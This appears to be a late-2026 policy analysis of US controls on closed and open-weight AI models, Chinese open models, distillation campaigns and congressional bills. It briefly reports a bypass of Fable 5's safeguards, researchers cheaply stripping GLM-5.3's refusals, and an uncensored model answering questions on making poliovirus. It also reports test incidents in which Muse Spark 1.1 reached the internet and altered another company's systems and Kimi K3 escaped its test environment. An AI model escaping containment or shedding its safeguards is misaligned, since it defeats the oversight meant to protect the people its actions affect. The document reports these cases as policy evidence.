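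The government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use the hacking abilities they were meant to block. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

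An unnamed official described the directive as a way to buy time. The models had to stay restricted until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take several weeks, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, work on standards for later models and tell officials about any malicious use it detected, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Several outlets thought officials had also worried that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading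 American model was unavailable, but Commerce did not give that as its reason.

How much time the directive bought depends on which ability mattered. If it was the minor bug-finding that Anthropic described, the directive probably bought none, because people could use GPT-5.5 instead. If the bypass opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, the directive did buy time, since no open-weight model was known to match them in June. But it also took the models away from defenders for two weeks or longer. The directive ended two days before the June order's first deadline for strengthening government systems, so agencies may not have finished the work that the delay was supposed to allow.

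The directive's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note, called it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person in the world. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or underlying technology. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

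Commerce might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access is almost like giving them the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this. Export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States do not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. Handing over a model's weights, however, probably does count as releasing technology. Export law therefore applies more easily to a private transfer of weights than to a chatbot, but it generally stops applying once the weights are public.

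### Whether the two policies are consistent

The exemption is defensible if closed models always gain a dangerous ability first and so provide the early warning NTIA hoped for. In the example of industrial control software, a 30-day review of the closed model in December would give officials about seven months' warning before the open-weight release in July. They could spend those months helping power companies repair their systems, and testing the open-weight model as well would teach them little more about what is possible.

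Recent models fit this pattern fairly well. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Adding a 30-day review would give officials roughly four months' warning before anyone could download a model of similar ability, and nearly seven months' warning before an American developer published one. These figures are for general ability, not hacking or biology.

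The policies are much harder to reconcile for an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones. Commerce acted against Fable 5 because someone reportedly got around its safeguards. Users can permanently remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the model off. Yet if an American company had planned to publish a model equal to Mythos 5 in August, the government would not have asked to see anything under the reported framework.

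No American company has done that, but Moonshot came close in November when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks. Anyone with enough computing power could then use the ability that Commerce had kept from foreigners in June. This means that controls on closed American models can only be temporary, whatever the government decides about American open ones. The June directive may still have been useful, since a few months can matter to defenders.

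A rule based on ability would treat open and closed models more consistently. The government could ask to test any new American model that seems clearly better at hacking than the best model already online, whether the developer plans to sell access or publish the weights. The rule would currently leave out most American open models, because Chinese open models are better. If an American developer decided to publish a leading model, the rule would cover it without a new decision.

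### Arguments over the exemption

One argument for the exemption is that reviewing an open model is pointless, since users can download the weights and remove any safeguards the government approved. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested this as a likely reason for the exemption, although no official has confirmed it.

Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects that reasoning in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He points out that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, for instance through fine-tuning, and that developers should still install them. This is only a partial answer, because the company running a closed model can detect misuse and stop it. A better answer is that the June order calls for tests of what a model can do, and removing safeguards does not remove its abilities.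 OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that a developer can strip out the safeguards itself and measure the result before release. If anything, such a test matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after release.

MacCarthy also describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked. Extending the current review to open models would not address this risk, because the order's tests cover only hacking.

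MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail the review, because a review accomplishes little if nobody can act on a bad result. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented American servers, both within reach of US law. A ban would push the model underground, as bans do with other illegal goods.

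Such a ban would probably stop many casual criminals. It would do much less against the users most likely to cause a disaster, which are foreign states and well-organized groups with their own computers. Peng's objection also concerns weights that are already public. If the government stopped an American company from publishing its weights, there would be no copies to track down, though a foreign developer could still publish an equivalent.

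Competition with China is probably the more important reason for the exemption. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and hoped the whole world would prefer American models, Tech Brew reported. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* says that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It argues that restricting American open releases would send even more developers to Chinese models.

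The exemption also followed a lobbying campaign. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in response to distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, defended open models in general, and MacCarthy partly credits them for the exemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before companies saw the framework. MacCarthy agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far by shielding them from safety checks.

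A 30-day review is much milder than a ban, so the warnings about losing the world's developers apply to it only weakly. It could still hurt a small company, which may find after a month's wait that nobody needs its model anymore. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes how two smaller developers, Reflection and Mistral, announced their models' scores in October, but Meta published the weights of a better model before either had released its own. Officials could reduce the harm by reviewing only models above a high threshold, or by finishing sooner when early results are reassuring.

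Because open models are exempt, most of the review work falls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Ramkumar's sources. Participation is voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky if someone raised safety concerns later. OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework. After the Fable episode, closed developers know that Commerce can cut off their customers' access overnight. Commerce could try sending a similar letter to a company about to publish weights, but the threat disappears once the weights are online.

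The uneven burden is partly justified, since those three companies have the most capable American models. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta and SpaceX might escape the review even for their closed models. The three companies also benefit from the review, because they have seen rules that others have not. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Those developers are exempt for now, but they cannot prepare for a review whose terms they do not know.

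MacCarthy thinks Meta's plans show the weakness of a rule that depends on how a company releases a model. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt the newer model from the same rigorous testing. Most of the serious incidents that summer involved closed models, but the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment.

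### No announced decision by December

The exemption may not have been meant to last. Mitchell's unnamed sources said officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage, added that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. A week later, PYMNTS reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models in the review.

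The administration does not appear to have announced a decision since then. The framework is still secret, so it could have been changed privately. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That referred to a ban on open models, however, and a government that rejects a ban can still want to test models before release.

American open models improved while the question remained unresolved. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, and Lambert called it by far the strongest American open model at the time. Without it and Reflection's model Beam, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the recent releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

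Better Chinese models were already online, so a month's review of these releases would have done the public little harm, though it might have taken some of the developers' attention. The decision will matter more if an American company prepares to publish a model better than anything China has released. Officials would have only the weeks before publication to act, so they would need to have already decided whether the review covers that model.

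### Talks with China

MacCarthy proposes responding to foreign releases by cooperating with China on a few narrow, shared dangers. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if it required every model sold or used there, open or closed, to pass its safety checks. He thinks exempting open models removes a reason for China to cooperate.

The United States and China began talking about AI risks. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. It kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the summit, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits.

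Neither government's announcement of these agreements mentions open weights. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. Their wording is nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". The leaders may have discussed open models privately, but they announced no commitment to limit them or to test them before release. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what would count as an incident.

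Trump's advisers have limited what the talks with China can lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An agreement by both countries to hold back dangerous weights would be hard to fit within that limit.

Testing seems a more promising subject for the talks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. Since China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, testing them before release would often mean testing open-weight models. American negotiators would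 then be recommending to China a precaution that their own government does not ask American developers to take, as far as anyone outside the government knows.

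## Congress in late 2026: the House report on Chinese open models and the bills

While the White House was deciding whether to review American open models, two House committees were investigating how much American companies rely on Chinese ones. On November 20, 2026, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The committees want the government to help American developers publish better open models and to keep Chinese models out of sensitive work. Other members of Congress have proposed bills that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model.

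### Chinese models in American products

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, opened the inquiry in April. The White House had accused China a week earlier of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The chairmen wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Over seven months, the committees collected company documents and internal test records, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers, security executives, federal agencies and academics. Some of their evidence is in a classified annex.

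The first of their five findings is that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, though the use is hard to track. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not reveal their use of these models. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an independent developer recognized the base model.

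The second finding is that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading ones, and that no American open model offers the same combination. The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on copying American models, that Beijing spreads open models to make other countries dependent on them, and that the risks are growing as the models improve.

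The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison only in part. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a downloaded file is usually easier than replacing a radio on a tower. The chairmen respond that buyers may not know what they need to replace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

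The House report's 12 recommendations fall into five groups: build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share threat information and strengthen defenses, penalize illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the measures, including an "AI bill of materials" to show buyers which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

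### The claim about six months

The chairmen wrote in their foreword that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main evidence is Anthropic's September finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old.

The five-month estimate is only slightly less than six months, and it depends on the method. Epoch AI estimated that the same model was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. The evidence shows a lag in hacking of around half a year, which is roughly the lag the chairmen said nobody should assume.

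The House Select Committee on China has varied in how far behind it says China is. Its earlier report on DeepSeek said the American lead was probably about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In April 2026, the committee wrote that weak chip manufacturing left China with "lagging model capabilities". That month Mahmood (2026), a witness at one of its hearings, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The committee has cited a short lag to argue for urgency and a long one as evidence that chip controls work, although both arguments could be right if the lag is about six months.

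The chairmen have a stronger case with the word "safely". A six-month lag is not very reassuring if the American model was already dangerous when its developer finished it. In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A criminal group could also easily afford to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. Researchers reduced its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

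The chairmen's other example is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker apparently did not need GLM-5.3, the open-weight model most capable at hacking. An American ban on publishing weights would not have kept the DeepSeek model from the attacker.

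### Chinese weights, but not American ones

The committees recommend more American open-weight releases and do not propose restricting them. The inquiry set out to examine, among other things, whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). On the day they published the report, the chairmen asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Both measures would go further than the 2025 AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models without paying for them.

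Biological weapons do not appear in the headings of the report's findings or recommendations, or in the main press accounts of it. The chairmen's evidence of dangerous abilities concerns hacking. Their case for more American releases is therefore weakest for models that could help someone make a pathogen, where the American lead might be longer and the damage harder to repair.

The inquiry produced some evidence about how useful American weights still are to China's armed forces. In July 2026, a tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required the supplier to integrate DeepSeek, IANS reported. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Two years earlier, Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. The tenders might reflect a rule about buying Chinese products, but they suggest that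 withholding American weights would now do little to delay such projects.

### Copying through a paid service

Keeping an American model's weights private does not by itself preserve the American lead if Chinese developers can distill the model, which means training their own model on its answers. Distillation does not require the weights, and it can give the new model some of the same abilities with less research and computing power. If the service also shows the model's reasoning, developers can train on the steps as well as the results.

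The committees' main government source for their argument is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reportedly bought access through "transfer stations", gray-market services that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software switched to another.

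Distillation changes how much time a restriction on weights can buy. In the earlier example, a closed American model gains an ability on January 1, an American open-weight release would follow on July 1, and a Chinese one on October 1. Suppose the Chinese developer can meet the October date only by distilling the closed model, and would otherwise need until the following January.

| American measure | First free download | Delay |
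|---|---|---|
| None | July 1 | None |
| Stop the American open release | October 1 | 3 months |
| Stop distillation | July 1 | None |
| Stop both | January 1 | 6 months |

Stopping distillation alone gains nothing against criminals, because they can download the American model in July. But combining it with a restriction on weights would double what the restriction achieves.

Published weights can also make distillation easier, because nobody can block a lab that runs the model on its own machines. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The other models on the list are closed, and several are much stronger, so gpt-oss-20b was probably a minor source.

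Some abilities should be harder to copy because a laboratory can collect answers only to questions that the service will answer, and closed models are designed to refuse detailed requests about pathogens or attack code. The agencies say the companies copied abilities including software engineering, mathematics, legal work and writing, but they do not list biology. Keeping weights private may therefore protect a heavily guarded ability better than a general one, although a developer that copies general programming skill will probably get a better hacking model too.

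### How much of China's progress is copied

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development. Their advisory lists which American models each company used and for what, but does not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have been counting later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, which is late even for those updates. The list is therefore weak evidence of how DeepSeek made the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington.

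The agencies also write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for much of June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, so Moonshot could probably have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stage of training. Within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for programming web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Copying alone does not easily explain that result, though the ranking covers a narrow skill.

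Other accounts attribute more of China's progress to its own work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional advisory commission, describes a cycle in which Chinese laboratories publish cheap models, people around the world adopt them, and that use helps the laboratories improve the next version. Chan (2026) told the Select Committee that China was working on every layer of AI, from chips to applications.

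China's chip shortage supports the committees' view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. But in government and independent tests, the best Chinese models are only months behind. Chinese developers must be making up the difference through better methods, distillation or both.

A better test of whether distillation is the core of Chinese development may be under way. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new defenses had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. If distillation is the core, Chinese progress should slow in 2027. The result will be clear only if other American companies adopt similar defenses, because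 otherwise Chinese laboratories can distill those companies' models instead.

Even perfect defenses would not stop Chinese laboratories from buying training data from American data-labeling firms. Those firms make about $500 million a year from these sales, according to a Forbes report that the committees cite.

### Whether China will keep publishing

An American restriction on open-weight models would delay criminals and terrorists for longer if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. That would not add to the delay for the Chinese state, which could still use the unpublished models.

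For now, China has strong reasons to keep publishing open models. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that publishing lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly offsets the chip shortage. It also lets Chinese chip makers adapt their products to leading models, and the government, banks and armed forces run the models offline. Companies benefit too. A product director at Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning that they will not send their data to a Chinese company's service but may download its model.

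Xi Jinping endorsed open models at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

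Some Chinese scholars have proposed limits on releasing open models. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a roundtable in May. Developers could release basic models after registering them, leading models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive would generally stay closed. Huang Li would forbid publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. China's commerce ministry has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

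The ministry went further on October 16 and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

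The exemption resembles the American one for published information, but the license requirement matters more. A new model is not public before its first release, so a developer would apparently need a simplified license to publish one that uses a listed technology. That would let Beijing refuse before release, the only time a refusal would work. The US government has no equivalent step. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so Beijing does not seem to have used the draft to stop leading releases so far.

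Some Chinese developers have also changed their licenses to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees regard this as the start of an effort to profit from users' dependence on their models. The new terms would do little to delay access to dangerous abilities, because a criminal would ignore a license that a company like Airbnb would obey, and download the same file.

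A Chinese rule like Huang's would do much more. If neither country's developers could publish a model that helps people make pathogens, the effectiveness of an American restriction would no longer depend on how quickly Chinese developers catch up. Each government would still need a way to check that the other was enforcing its rule, and developers elsewhere could still publish.

### Three bills on dangerous models

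By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on leading AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing program and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | How the government could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
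| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Require approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block release |

Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rule for open weights in any of the three bills, so the effect on open models would depend largely on how each bill defines a release. If posting weights counts, as it would in ordinary language, the MONITOR Act would affect open models most directly, because every advanced American model would need approval before publication. The Act would create a standing power to license publication, which no agency has today, and developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment.

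Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would test models before companies used them, even internally. Officials could then learn of a danger months before a planned open release, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If that liability extended to altered copies of a model the developer had published, few companies would risk publishing a capable AI agent, even without a ban.

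The FRONTIER Act would probably constrain open releases least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version, introduced in July, based its requirements on the developer's size. If the revised bill keeps that approach, a small company could face lighter duties than a large one for an equally dangerous open model.

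A delayed start could weaken the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if the act passed in January 2027. If open models trail closed ones by six months, people could download models as good as today's leading closed ones a year before then.

The act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies' models improve. Such limits would slow Chinese developers too if they rely mainly on distilling American models, but would let them catch up sooner if they rely mainly on their own work.

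None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Garbarino and Moolenaar will also lose their chairmanships.

### Foreign models already online

No American law can recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. The powers that Hashim and colleagues describe apply mainly to developers and their releases. A court could order a Chinese developer to pay damages under the SAFE AI Act, but the damages would be hard to collect from a company with no property in the United States.

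An American restriction could also remain in force after a foreign release has left it with nothing to protect. BIS planned for this in its 2025 export rule, and a similar clause in any of the three bills would require officials to check whether a restriction was still delaying anyone. The SAFE AI Act might let the Secretary consider foreign models when deciding whether a release is unacceptably dangerous.

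Other proposals would directly limit who may use Chinese models. Zhou reports that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies and models substantially derived from those models, probably including Anysphere's Composer 2.

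These rules could protect the government from hidden flaws or sudden changes in a Chinese supplier's terms, but they would not delay an attacker, who can still download the models. The White House is considering a milder measure that would require American companies to publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to The Jerusalem Post.
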